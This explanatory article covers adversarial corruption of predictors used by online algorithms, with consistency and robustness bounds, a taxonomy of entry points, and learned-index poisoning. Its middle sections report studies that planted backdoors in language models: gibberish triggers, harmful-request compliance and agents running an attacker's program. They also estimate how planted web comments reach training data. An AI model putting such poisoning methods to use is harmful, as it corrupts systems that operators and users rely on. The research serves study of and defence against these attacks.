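# Where an adversary can corrupt the predictions that online algorithms use

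## Online algorithms, predictors and the points where data enters

An online algorithm must act on each request as it arrives, without knowing later requests. Computers use such algorithms to decide which pages to keep in fast memory, which job to process next and how many servers to hold ready. Since 2018, researchers have increasingly paired them with a predictor, a machine-learned model whose output, the prediction, substitutes for some of the missing knowledge of the future. Good predictions improve the algorithm's decisions. Engineers train the predictor on collected data, feed it live data and replace it from time to time, so an outsider who can alter the training data, the live data or the replacement model gains some influence over what the algorithm does.

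The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them once for B. The season lasts T days, but she does not know T. If she knew it, she would buy on the first day when T is at least B and rent throughout otherwise, so the best cost in hindsight is the smaller of B and T. The competitive ratio of a purchase rule is the largest value, over all possible seasons, of her cost divided by that optimum. Without a forecast, the best deterministic rule is to rent for B − 1 days and buy on day B. In the worst case she pays 2B − 1 when B would have been enough, a ratio of about 2. A rule that draws the purchase day at random can bring the expected ratio down to e/(e − 1), about 1.58.

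The same choice between a cheap short commitment and an expensive long one is common in computing. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a company that must either pay for cloud servers on demand or reserve them for a year.

### The ski-rental rule

Suppose a predictor now forecasts T. The obvious strategy is for the skier to follow the forecast, buying on the first day if it is at least B and otherwise renting for the whole season. She pays the optimum if the forecast is correct. But if the forecast is below B and the season is long, she keeps renting, and the ratio of her cost to the optimum has no upper limit.

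*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented in 2018) corrects this with a small change, a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1 that is fixed before the season starts. If the forecast is at least B, the skier buys at the start of day ⌈λB⌉, which is λB rounded up. If the forecast is below B, she buys at the start of day ⌈B/λ⌉. A smaller λ means more trust in the forecast, since it makes her buy earlier when the forecast is at least B and later when it is below B.

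If the forecast is correct and at least B, the skier rents for ⌈λB⌉ − 1 days and then buys skis for B, paying at most B + λB. The optimum is B, so her ratio is at most 1 + λ. If the forecast is correct and below B, the season ends before day ⌈B/λ⌉, so she rents throughout and pays the optimum. The rule's consistency, its competitive ratio when the prediction is correct, is therefore 1 + λ.

Robustness is the competitive ratio when the prediction may be arbitrarily wrong. If the forecast is for a long season, the worst case is that the season ends on day ⌈λB⌉, just after the skier buys. She has then paid B + ⌈λB⌉ − 1, whereas renting throughout would have cost ⌈λB⌉, so the ratio is at most 1 + 1/λ. If the forecast is for a short season, the worst case is that the season reaches day ⌈B/λ⌉, when she buys after renting for ⌈B/λ⌉ − 1 days. She pays at most B/λ + B, whereas buying on the first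 day would have cost B, so the ratio is again at most 1 + 1/λ.

Numbers make the trade easier to see. Let B = 100 and λ = 1/2, and let the season run for 1000 days, so that the optimum is 100. A correct forecast sends the skier to the shop on day 50, after 49 days of rent, and she pays 149. Now let an adversary corrupt the forecast so that it predicts a short season. She waits until day 200 and pays 199 + 100 = 299. A skier who obeys the corrupted forecast blindly pays 1000. Other values of λ move the two costs of the hedged rule in opposite directions:

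| λ | Purchase day, long forecast | Cost if the forecast is correct | Purchase day, short forecast | Cost if the forecast is corrupted | Consistency and robustness bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 10 | 109 | 1000 | 1099 | 1.1 and 11 |
| 1/4 | 25 | 124 | 400 | 499 | 1.25 and 5 |
| 1/2 | 50 | 149 | 200 | 299 | 1.5 and 3 |
| 1 | 100 | 199 | 100 | 199 | 2 and 2 |

At λ = 1 the forecast has no effect and the rule is the classical one. At λ = 1/10 the corrupted forecast costs the hedged skier more than following it without hedging would have, because she buys on the last day of the season. The bound of 11 still holds but offers little protection.

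Wei and Zhang give a short proof that no deterministic rule can avoid this trade-off between benefiting from a correct forecast and being exposed to a false one. Suppose the forecast is well above B and a rule guarantees consistency 1 + λ. If the forecast is correct, the optimum is B, so the skier must buy by some day t, no later than about day λB. An opponent who knows the rule can end the season on day t. The skier then pays t + B − 1 against an optimum of t, and for large B the ratio approaches 1 + 1/λ when t is about λB.

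Randomness helps somewhat. Kumar and colleagues also give a rule that draws the purchase day from a probability distribution. At λ = 1/2 and B = 100, its expected ratios are about 1.27 for consistency and 2.61 for robustness. The proof assumes an opponent who fixes the season without seeing the draw, so the protection depends partly on keeping the random numbers secret. The choice of distribution also matters. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that tossing a coin at the start to choose between an algorithm that follows the prediction blindly and a safe one gives no robustness at all. In the 1000-day season above, a fair coin would cost the skier 599.50 on average, and this average would grow with the length of the season.

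Consistency and robustness describe a perfect forecast and a hopeless one. For the ground between them the literature uses smoothness, a bound on the competitive ratio that grows with the prediction error. Write η for the error, here the number of days between the forecast and the true season. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ratio of the deterministic rule is at most

1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) × optimum),

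or 1 + 1/λ if that is smaller. With the example's numbers and a season of 100 days or more, this is 1.5 + η/50. An error of 10 days guarantees a ratio of at most 1.7. At 75 days the expression reaches 3, and from there the robustness bound takes over.

Some algorithms perform much worse when the prediction is only slightly wrong. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) studies a searcher who looks for a target hidden on a line by walking out and back in alternate directions, going farther each time. The best-known algorithm with predictions times its turns so that one of them falls exactly on the predicted position. One setting of it gives consistency 3 and robustness 9. But if the target lies slightly beyond the predicted point, the searcher turns round just short of it and has to search the whole of the other side before coming back, so the ratio jumps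 from 3 to nearly 9. Benomar and Perchet call such algorithms brittle. They fix the problem by multiplying the prediction by a random factor, which makes consistency somewhat worse. An adversary needs only a tiny change in the prediction to exploit a brittle algorithm, so limiting how far anyone can shift the prediction gives the operator very little protection.

### From collected data to a decision

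A forecast might be corrupted at several points between the collection of training data and the purchase decision. Suppose the company that rents or reserves servers wants to forecast T, the number of days for which a new workload will need a machine. It collects records of earlier workloads, including who started them, what they asked for and how long they ran. Its engineers train a model on these records, which sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it maps an input to a forecast. The engineers test the model and release it by copying a weights file, which holds the parameters, and a feature configuration, which lists the measurements the model reads, to the production machines. When a workload arrives, the model takes in live measurements of the system and some features of the request. If the predictor is a language model, other software may also fetch documents, such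 as a customer's announcement or a news story, and add them to its input. The model outputs a number of days, and the purchase rule checks whether that number is at least B.

There are four entry points on this path, places where an adversary can write something that changes predictions.

Training data enters first. A customer who opens many accounts, starts workloads and cancels them after a week adds records of short workloads to the company's history, and a model fitted to that history will be biased towards short forecasts. Using the model in the purchase rule means assuming that the records describe ordinary use, in roughly the proportions in which it will recur.

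A model update is any change to the deployed predictor's parameters, weights file or feature configuration. An adversary who can alter an update does not need to influence training, because the altered file goes straight into production. Here the company relies on the file in production being the one its engineers trained and tested.

Telemetry means the live measurements and records of a running system, including features taken from incoming requests. Some of it comes from the company's own instruments, and some comes from the people whose requests the algorithm is about to handle, who may gain from a particular forecast. The measurements have to reflect the state of the system.

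Retrieval context is the set of documents that software fetches for a language model at prediction time. It is the input that the widest range of people could write, because the documents may come from the open web. The company assumes that nobody wrote them to influence the forecast.

Each of these four conditions is a trust assumption, meaning that a stated guarantee depends on it and the algorithm cannot check it. For the skier, that guarantee is the consistency bound of 1 + λ, which holds only when the forecast is correct. The purchase rule receives the forecast as a number, which does not show who influenced it. Provided that the rest of the system behaves as the theorem assumes, the robustness bound holds even if all four conditions fail, because it covers every possible forecast.

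### Training time and inference time

Training-time manipulation, or poisoning, changes the predictor's learned parameters, while inference-time manipulation changes the inputs to a predictor whose parameters are fixed.

How long an attack affects predictions depends on where the false data enters. Poisoned parameters affect predictions until someone replaces them, even if the adversary has left, and a replacement trained on the same records will have the same fault. A false measurement affects only the predictions that use it before it drops out of the input. A false document doesn't change the model, but it may stay in an index for months and corrupt every prediction that retrieves it. To recover from poisoning, the operator must find clean data or an older model, whereas after an inference-time attack, removing the false input is enough to make the next prediction sound.

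A few cases are hard to classify as either training-time or inference-time manipulation. An altered feature configuration feeds the wrong measurements to unchanged learned parameters, so its mechanism is that of inference-time manipulation, but it persists until someone rolls back the release. When a predictor retrains on live data, one false measurement can corrupt both the current prediction and the parameters learned later. A backdoor requires both stages. The adversary poisons the training data so that the model behaves normally until a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then supplies the trigger at a chosen moment. A backdoor counts as training-time manipulation because the poisoning changes the parameters, even though the adversary can delay its effect indefinitely.

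*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage. It classifies attacks by when the adversary acts, whereas the definitions above classify them by what changes, but the two agree in most cases. The taxonomy covers predictive systems, which output a label or a number, separately from generative ones such as language models, so the four entry points fall under several of its headings.

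| Entry point | What the adversary changes | How long the effect lasts | Nearest NIST category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Learned parameters | Until retraining on clean data | Data poisoning |
| Model update | Parameters, weights file or feature configuration | Until a rollback or a clean release | Model poisoning, including supply-chain attacks |
| Telemetry | Measurements in the input | While the false values remain in the input | Evasion |
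| Retrieval context | Documents in the input | While the documents remain retrievable | Indirect prompt injection |

The terms in the lower half of the table fit only loosely. In research, evasion usually means changing an input so slightly that it still resembles the original, such as by putting a few stickers on a road sign. Someone who falsifies a traffic counter doesn't need to keep the change small. Indirect prompt injection usually means hiding instructions in a document that a language model will read, but a fabricated news story can mislead a forecaster without containing any instructions.

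Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity. An attacker who steals an engineer's password and swaps the weights file is therefore a borderline case, though the purchase rule receives the same bad forecast however the attack is classified.

The 2025 text is still the latest final edition. NIST (2026) released a public draft of a new one on November 9, 2026, with comments open until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, which take actions as well as produce outputs. It still classifies attacks by the stage of the life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

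In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues observe that widely used machine-learning methods lack the security proofs that cryptographers can sometimes give. They add that people adopt most defences because they seem to work in practice, and that a new attack may break them. The skier's bound of 1 + 1/λ is a different sort of protection, because it limits how much a corrupted prediction can cost the skier without guaranteeing that the predictor will resist corruption.

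### Errors that someone chooses

The theory of online algorithms with predictions includes both accidental and deliberate errors in the prediction error η. Zhao and colleagues open their survey with an accidental one, in which a hypothetical autoscaler, a program that adds and removes servers, runs too many machines because its training data predates a change in the workload. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such failures and classify only deliberate interference. A worst-case bound covers both kinds of error because it holds for every forecast, but how well the algorithm actually performs for an operator within that bound depends a good deal on which kind occurs.

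With B = 100 and λ = 1/2 as before, the effect of a wrong forecast depends on the length of the season. If a season of 100 days is forecast to be short, the skier rents throughout and pays 100 instead of the 149 she would have paid after a correct forecast, so the mistake saves her 49. If a season of 99 days is forecast to be long, she pays 149 instead of 99 and loses 50. A forecaster whose honest errors run to a few days will mostly misclassify seasons close to 100 days, where these gains and losses nearly cancel. An adversary would target seasons of 200 days or more, where a false forecast of a short season always raises the cost from 149 to 299. If two forecasts in every hundred are wrong, the forecaster is 98% accurate whether the errors are honest or chosen by an adversary. Honest near-misses may hardly change the skier's total cost over a hundred seasons, but the adversary's two errors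 add 300.

This matters for the choice of λ, which the operator has to set before the error is known, as Zhao and colleagues stress. The natural guide is the predictor's record. A record of honest errors is good evidence about future honest errors, but poor evidence about an adversary who has not yet started, or who lets the predictor do well until a high-stakes decision comes up. Averages fail for a similar reason. Zhao and colleagues mention a line of work in which each prediction is independently correct with at least some fixed probability. Accidental errors might come close to fitting that assumption, but one poisoned model can be wrong about every long season at once.

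Theorists use "adversary" to mean an imaginary opponent in a proof who chooses both the season and the forecast to make the ratio as bad as possible. Benomar and Perchet's formula for robustness takes the worst case over both. A real adversary is often weaker because it can corrupt the forecast but can't change the season. If the snow will last 150 days, the skier pays 149 after a correct forecast and 150 after a false one, so the corruption adds only one day's rent. In computing, however, whoever corrupts the forecast may also send the requests, and can then choose both the input and the forecast.

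### What describes an adversary

A statement that a system resists corruption means little until it specifies the adversary. Four things need stating.

An adversary's access consists of which entry points it can write to and what it can do there. An adversary who can only add records has less power than one who can alter existing ones. Vassilev and colleagues also describe adversaries who can submit training examples but cannot choose their labels, as happens when someone uploads a malicious program to a shared collection and antivirus tools label it. Query access, the ability to send inputs to the model and observe the outputs, does not change the predictor, but it lets an adversary test attacks before using them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent attacks that use query access can fool a classifier with typically fewer than 1000 queries.

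The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by how much the adversary knows, from white-box attacks, in which the adversary knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings, through gray-box attacks to black-box attacks, in which the adversary knows little or nothing about the system. Analysts study the white-box case to find the worst damage an attack can do, though few real attackers know that much. An adversary attacking an online algorithm can also learn its decision rule. One who knows that B = 100 and λ = 1/2 knows that a forecast of 99 days does as much harm as a forecast of 3, and that the harm peaks in seasons of at least 200 days. A patient observer could work out these two numbers and the threshold from the skier's purchases, without seeing the model.

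The corruption budget limits how much data the adversary can alter, as a count or a share. Vassilev and colleagues describe an intrusion detector based on the assumption that malicious examples make up less than 2% of the training data. Such a budget measures changes to the predictor's input, and it is hard to convert into the output error, in days, that the smoothness bound uses. In the example, the smallest error that brings the skier close to her worst ratio is 50 days. This happens when the forecast is 100 days but the season lasts 50, and she pays 149 instead of 50. The number of false records needed to move a forecast by 50 days depends on the predictor and can't be derived from the analysis of the purchase rule.

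The adversary's goal affects how visible the attack will be. In an availability attack, the adversary wants to disrupt the service for everyone. In an integrity attack, the adversary wants to control particular predictions. Privacy attacks extract information from a model without changing its predictions, so they have little bearing on online decisions. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning aimed at general disruption usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, because accuracy drops overall, while poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases is notoriously hard to defend against. With an online algorithm, the adversary usually wants something beyond the prediction, such as a higher bill for the operator or an earlier place in the queue. Changing a forecast from 100 days to 99 can cost the skier 150, while an error of any size achieves nothing if it leaves the purchase day unchanged.

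## Corrupted training samples: set cover, Steiner tree and language models

A corruption budget is hard to convert into a forecast error. For a few online problems, *Online Algorithms with a Sample* (Hebbar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conversion by bounding the algorithm's cost directly in terms of the number of training examples an adversary has altered. For language models, which some operators now use as predictors, the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers poison the training data and test the finished model.

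### An algorithm that sees part of its input

Before any of n requests arrive, the algorithm receives a random sample of pn of them, where p is the fraction sampled. The rest then arrive one by one, in an order that an opponent may choose. In the corrupted version, an adversary sees the sample first and replaces any k of its items with whatever it likes. The algorithm receives the altered sample and cannot tell which items are false. Hebbar and colleagues point out that such an algorithm serves as both the trained model and the decision rule.

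One problem they study is the online Steiner tree. For example, a cable company has to connect houses to an exchange. Requests arrive one at a time, and the company must immediately lay cable from each house to the company's existing network. The optimum is the shortest network that joins all the houses to the exchange.

Another problem is set cover. The algorithm can buy any of m sets, each with a price, and every element that arrives must belong to at least one set the algorithm has bought. For example, a firm might license software packages as its staff ask for features. Each package is a set, and each feature is an element. If none of the firm's current packages provides a requested feature, the firm must immediately license one that does.

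A natural greedy rule for the cable company is to join each new house to the nearest point already on the network. With no sample, this rule has a competitive ratio of O(log n), where O means "up to a constant factor". To see why, suppose we walk around the outside of the shortest network and list the houses in the order they appear. This gives a loop through all the houses that is at most twice as long as the network. If we pair up neighbours on the loop, the house that arrives later in each pair can connect to the earlier one, so these later houses together need at most the loop's length of cable. Pairing up the remaining half of the houses adds at most the same length again, and after about log₂ n rounds there are none left.

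With an uncorrupted sample, the company first connects the sampled houses, which divide the loop into stretches of about 1/p houses each. Pairing within a stretch takes only about log₂(1/p) rounds, so the ratio falls to O(log 1/p), regardless of the number of houses.

### How much k alterations can hide

The adversary's best attack is to hide a neighbourhood of about k/p houses. Each house is in the sample with probability p, so about k of them are, and the adversary replaces those k with dummies. The sample then contains no houses from that neighbourhood. When requests to connect the hidden houses arrive, the company is no better off than it would be without a sample, and no online algorithm can guarantee a ratio below the order of log(k/p) for that many houses. The number of these houses in the sample varies, but it is at most k often enough for the argument to work. With p = 0.1, fifty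 alterations can hide about 500 houses, because about one house in ten is sampled.

Dummies can also waste money. If the company began by connecting every house in its sample, a single dummy a thousand kilometres away would add a ruinous cost. Hebbar and colleagues therefore shuffle the sample and use only a prefix, the items up to some point in the shuffled order. With k false items among pn, the first false one appears at about position pn/k on average. The items before it are all genuine, and are close to a random sample with share p/k instead of p. Replacing p with p/k in the argument for the honest case turns log(1/p) into log(k/p), which matches what the hiding attack forces.

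The company can't see where the honest prefix ends, so it uses its spending to limit how much of the shuffled sample it connects. It starts with the greedy rule alone. Each time its greedy spending has roughly doubled, it sets a budget equal to that spending and connects the longest prefix of the sample it can afford. Dummies therefore increase the total cost by at most a constant factor. Once the greedy spending is comparable with the cost of the optimal network, the budget covers the whole honest prefix, because the optimal network also has to reach those real houses. The company may also connect a few dummies beyond the honest prefix if they fit within the budget.

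However, the adversary chooses its alterations after seeing the sample. It could, for instance, remove a certain house unless the rest of the sample matches a particular list, so that the presence of that house would reveal the rest of the sample. The honest prefix is then no longer a uniformly random sample. For set cover, Hebbar and colleagues prove that it stays close enough to uniform. Over the first pn/(4k) draws, all but an expected O(k/p) of the remaining items keep at least half the chance of coming next that they would have under uniform sampling.

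When k items in the sample are false, the set cover ratio rises from O(log(1/p) · log m + log n) to O(log(k/p) · log m + log n). The algorithm covers elements with the sets it bought for the sample and with a standard online algorithm. If both miss an element, it buys the cheapest set that contains it. With an honest sample, buying the cheapest set for every element that the sample's sets miss could cost on the order of 1/p times too much. The algorithm therefore runs the standard method at a setting where it misses any given element with probability at most p. This cancels the factor of 1/p but makes the ratio grow with log(1/p). With k false items, the excess factor can grow to k/p, so the probability of a miss must fall to p/k, and the ratio grows with log(k/p).

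The example is a town of 10,000 houses with p = 0.1, so the sample has 1,000 houses. The last column gives the base-2 logarithm in the Steiner tree bound, without the bound's constant factor.

| Altered houses (k) | Share of the sample | Houses the adversary can hide (about k/p) | Logarithm in the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 50 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 5% | 500 | 9.0 |
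| 500 | 50% | 5,000 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 13.3 |

The logarithm is also 13.3 for a company with no sample, so a wholly false sample is no worse than having none, up to a constant factor. Altering about 32 houses, 3% of the sample, removes half of the improvement, and the adversary must alter the other 968 to remove the rest. At k = 50 the honest prefix is about 20 houses long, so the guarantee uses only about 20 of the sample's 950 honest houses. These figures describe how the bound grows and do not predict the company's actual costs.

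Neither algorithm has to be given k. The Steiner tree algorithm takes only the map, the exchange and the altered sample as inputs, and k appears only in its analysis. The set cover algorithm needs an estimate of k to set its chance of a miss, but Hebbar and colleagues show that it can guess. It starts at 3 and raises the guess whenever last-resort purchases pass a threshold. Each increase doubles the logarithm of the guess, so the early guesses increase the final cost by only a constant factor.

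The operator still needs to know k to tell how strong the guarantee is. A cable company that expects at most 5 false houses when there are 50 gets a weaker bound than it expects and doesn't find out. The theorem also assumes that the rest of the sample is a random selection from the requests that will actually arrive, so last year's houses don't qualify if building has moved to the other side of town.

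### Predictors trained on honest examples

Earlier work on training predictors for online algorithms requires every example to be uncorrupted. In *A Regression Approach to Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, Anand, Ge and colleagues (2022) show that H · d/ε examples, up to a constant factor, suffice for a competitive ratio of 1 + ε. Each example pairs some features, such as which users are active in a data centre, with the correct answer, such as the load they produced. H is the range of possible optimal costs on a logarithmic scale, and d measures the complexity of the functions the learner may fit.

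The learner minimises a loss based on the competitive ratio instead of the usual statistical error, so mispredicting a user whose few jobs hardly affect the outcome adds little to the loss.

The proof requires the training examples and the future input to come from the same probability distribution, and poisoning breaks that premise. In the data-centre example, the training data comes from the people whose jobs the algorithm will later place. One of them could run light jobs during training and heavy ones afterwards. Anand and colleagues extend the result to cases where no function available to the learner fits perfectly. The extension still assumes a single distribution, so it covers a model that is too simple but not falsified data. Collecting more examples reduces random error but does not remove a bias shared by all of them.

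Their basic decision rule limits the harm because it has consistency 1 + ε and robustness O(1/ε), the same kind of trade-off as in ski rental.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many false examples it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text.

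The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each contained an ordinary passage, then a fixed trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded.

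The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell by a factor of about 22 with little effect on the result.

Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference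 to the attack's success.

Producing gibberish on cue is a very simple behaviour, which the team chose partly because they could measure it without further training. Developers normally train a model further before releasing it, and in a limited test by Souly and colleagues, this removed the backdoors planted during pretraining, the first and largest stage. More training on clean text also gradually weakened the German backdoor. Gibberish would be a poor way to attack a purchase rule, because the operator would see at once that the forecast was not a number. An attacker would need a backdoor that produces a believable but wrong forecast, which this experiment did not include.

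### Harder behaviours need more documents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, later tested a more ambitious backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run the attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, about 500,000 documents, for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then gave each model clean further training as an agent that types commands into a computer. The largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a standard test would not have exposed them.

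Poisoned documents that stated the rule in plain prose worked far better than ones that imitated a conversation, which reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger. This makes it harder to filter out poison by its format.

At 250 documents, however, the attack failed in every run that Hu and colleagues tried, and at 2,500 the best success rate was 1.4%. They also tested all three model sizes with 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, training larger models on more text. The success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither the number of documents, which stayed the same, nor their share of the training data, which fell from 0.07% to 0.025% to 0.01%, explains these results. But each figure comes from a single run, and chance may account for much of the difference. In the main experiment, repeated runs of an identical set-up with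 the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

*SilentCall* (2026) also supports the view that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but it finds a higher threshold. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, meant to make an agent call a tool without the user noticing. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, which covered a hundredfold range. The share still affected secrecy, because without enough clean data the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent.

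*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial theory of why dilution helps so little. It analyses a single artificial neuron and calculates how strong a trigger must be as the poisoned share π shrinks. If training hardly changes which features the neuron detects, the strength has to grow in proportion to π^(−1/2). If training can form new features, as it does in large networks, π^(−1/4) is enough. For a 22-fold drop in the share, the trigger would have to be 4.7 times as strong in the first case and 2.2 times in the second. The share still matters in this model, but much less than one might expect. This is consistent with a near-constant count of poisoned samples being enough, but the paper does not derive that result.

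### How planted text reaches a training set

Developers take most of their pretraining text from crawls of the public web, so an attacker can try to plant text there. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left on someone else's web page would end up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They simulated an attack by replacing real comments with poisoned ones in the stored copies. Of the poisoned comments, 71.9% survived plain-text extraction, and only 5.5% of those passed the format, language and quality filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training set. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%.

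At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final training set would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Matching the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would require trying nearly 400 million pages.

Even the smaller number is probably optimistic for the attacker. The planted comments averaged 38 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so a page with one planted comment contains much less poisoned text. Graf and colleagues also did not post to live sites, whose spam protection might have stopped many of the comments. Using the same method, they ruled out online advertisements as a route, because the stored pages do not include the advertisements' text.

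To see whether comments change a model, Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, shifted towards the favoured company by 19 percentage points. Clean instruction tuning reduced the shift to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, it reduced the shift from 18.6 points to 7.4. Larger models therefore kept less of the poisoning's effect, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments they kept more. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different follow-up training, and nobody has yet worked out which difference reversed the trend.

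Other routes give the attacker more control. Some datasets are lists of web addresses instead of files, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M this way at about $60. That is about 40,000 of the dataset's roughly 400 million captioned images. For Wikipedia, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its tokens, equivalent to about 0.27% of an earlier version of Dolma.

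An attacker may not need to corrupt the training set. A forecaster that searches the web could retrieve the same planted comment at prediction time, and someone who supplies the trained weights can insert the backdoor directly.

### Counting false examples or measuring their share

Designers often state a corruption budget as a share, as with the intrusion detector whose training data was supposed to be less than 2% malicious. For the cable company, 2% of a 1,000-house sample is 20 houses, which gives a logarithm of 7.6. If the town grows to a million houses and p stays at 0.1, 2% of the sample is 2,000 houses and the logarithm rises to 14.3. If the adversary can still alter only 20 houses, now 0.02% of the sample, the logarithm stays at 7.6. The Steiner tree bound depends on k and p, so adding houses doesn't change it when both stay fixed.

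Neither the theorem nor the language-model finding implies the other, although they look similar. The theorem limits the harm that any k alterations can do to algorithms designed to withstand them, and each doubling of k adds one to the logarithm. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for one attack on models with no special defence. Their result doesn't limit what 250 documents, or even 100, could do if someone wrote better ones.

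Whether the number of false records or their share matters more probably depends on how much honest data contradicts them. Suppose the cloud company from the first section forecasts how long a workload will last by averaging past workloads of the same type, and reserves a server if the forecast is at least 100 days. An adversary adds 50 false records of 7 days each. If the type is common, with 1,000 honest records averaging 120 days, the forecast drops only to about 115 days and the company still reserves a server. If the type is rare, with 10 honest records averaging 120 days, the forecast drops to about 26 days and the company wrongly decides to rent. Records on other types of workload don't change the forecast, even if there are so many that the false records are a tiny share of the whole database. A backdoor trigger is the extreme case, because clean text contains no examples of it.

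## Adversarial keys in a learned database index

A learned database index is trained on the data it stores, so anyone who can insert a record can influence the model. The cloud company, by contrast, trains its forecaster on old records and then applies it to new workloads.

A database index finds a record from its key, such as an order number or a timestamp. If the keys are in a sorted array, the index needs to find the key's rank, which is its position in the array. The standard index is a B-tree or its close variant, the B+-tree. A lookup moves down a tree of stored keys, narrowing the range at each level, so its time grows with the logarithm of the number of keys and hardly depends on what the keys are. A learned index instead predicts the rank with a model fitted to the keys, then searches the array near the predicted position to correct any error. *The PGM-index* (Ferragina and Vinciguerra,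 2019) gives the extreme case of keys that are consecutive integers starting at a. Subtracting a from a key gives its position, so a single line replaces the whole tree however many keys there are.

A learned index combines a prediction with a fallback, as the ski-rental rule does, and a bad prediction makes it search more or use more memory. It is not an online algorithm in the full sense, though, because knowing later queries would hardly help it answer the current one.

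### Covering the keys with line segments

Plotting the keys against their ranks gives a rising sequence of points. The PGM-index (short for Piecewise Geometric Model) fits straight line segments to these points. Each segment predicts the rank of every key in its range to within ε positions, where ε is a whole number that the operator sets. The program that builds the index starts from the smallest key and extends each segment for as long as some line stays within ε of every point in it, then starts a new one.

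For each lookup, the database finds the segment that covers the key, computes the predicted position and runs a binary search over the ε positions on either side. The builder makes the right segment quick to find by fitting a second layer of segments to the starting keys of the first layer, and repeating this until one segment is left at the top.

Each segment stores one key and two numbers, whether it covers ten keys or a hundred thousand. The size of the index therefore depends on how closely a few straight lines fit the data. Ferragina and Vinciguerra reported an index more than four orders of magnitude smaller than a B-tree, with lookups at least as fast. The open-source search engine Manticore Search now uses the PGM-index.

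### How two keys turn one segment into three

Inserting a key raises the rank of every larger key by one. If the new key falls inside a segment, the keys after it move up while the keys before it keep their ranks, and one line may no longer fit both groups. A segment that lies wholly above the new key is unharmed, since raising its line by one restores the fit.

Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, designed an attack that exploits this. They illustrate it with ε = 1 and a set of keys that fits on one segment until two inserted keys, which they call poison keys, force the builder to use three. The same thing happens if the legitimate keys are three short runs starting at 0, 100 and 200, and the adversary inserts 3 and 103:

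| Key | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 200 | 201 | 202 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank before | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 4 | 5 | 6 | – | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Rank after | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

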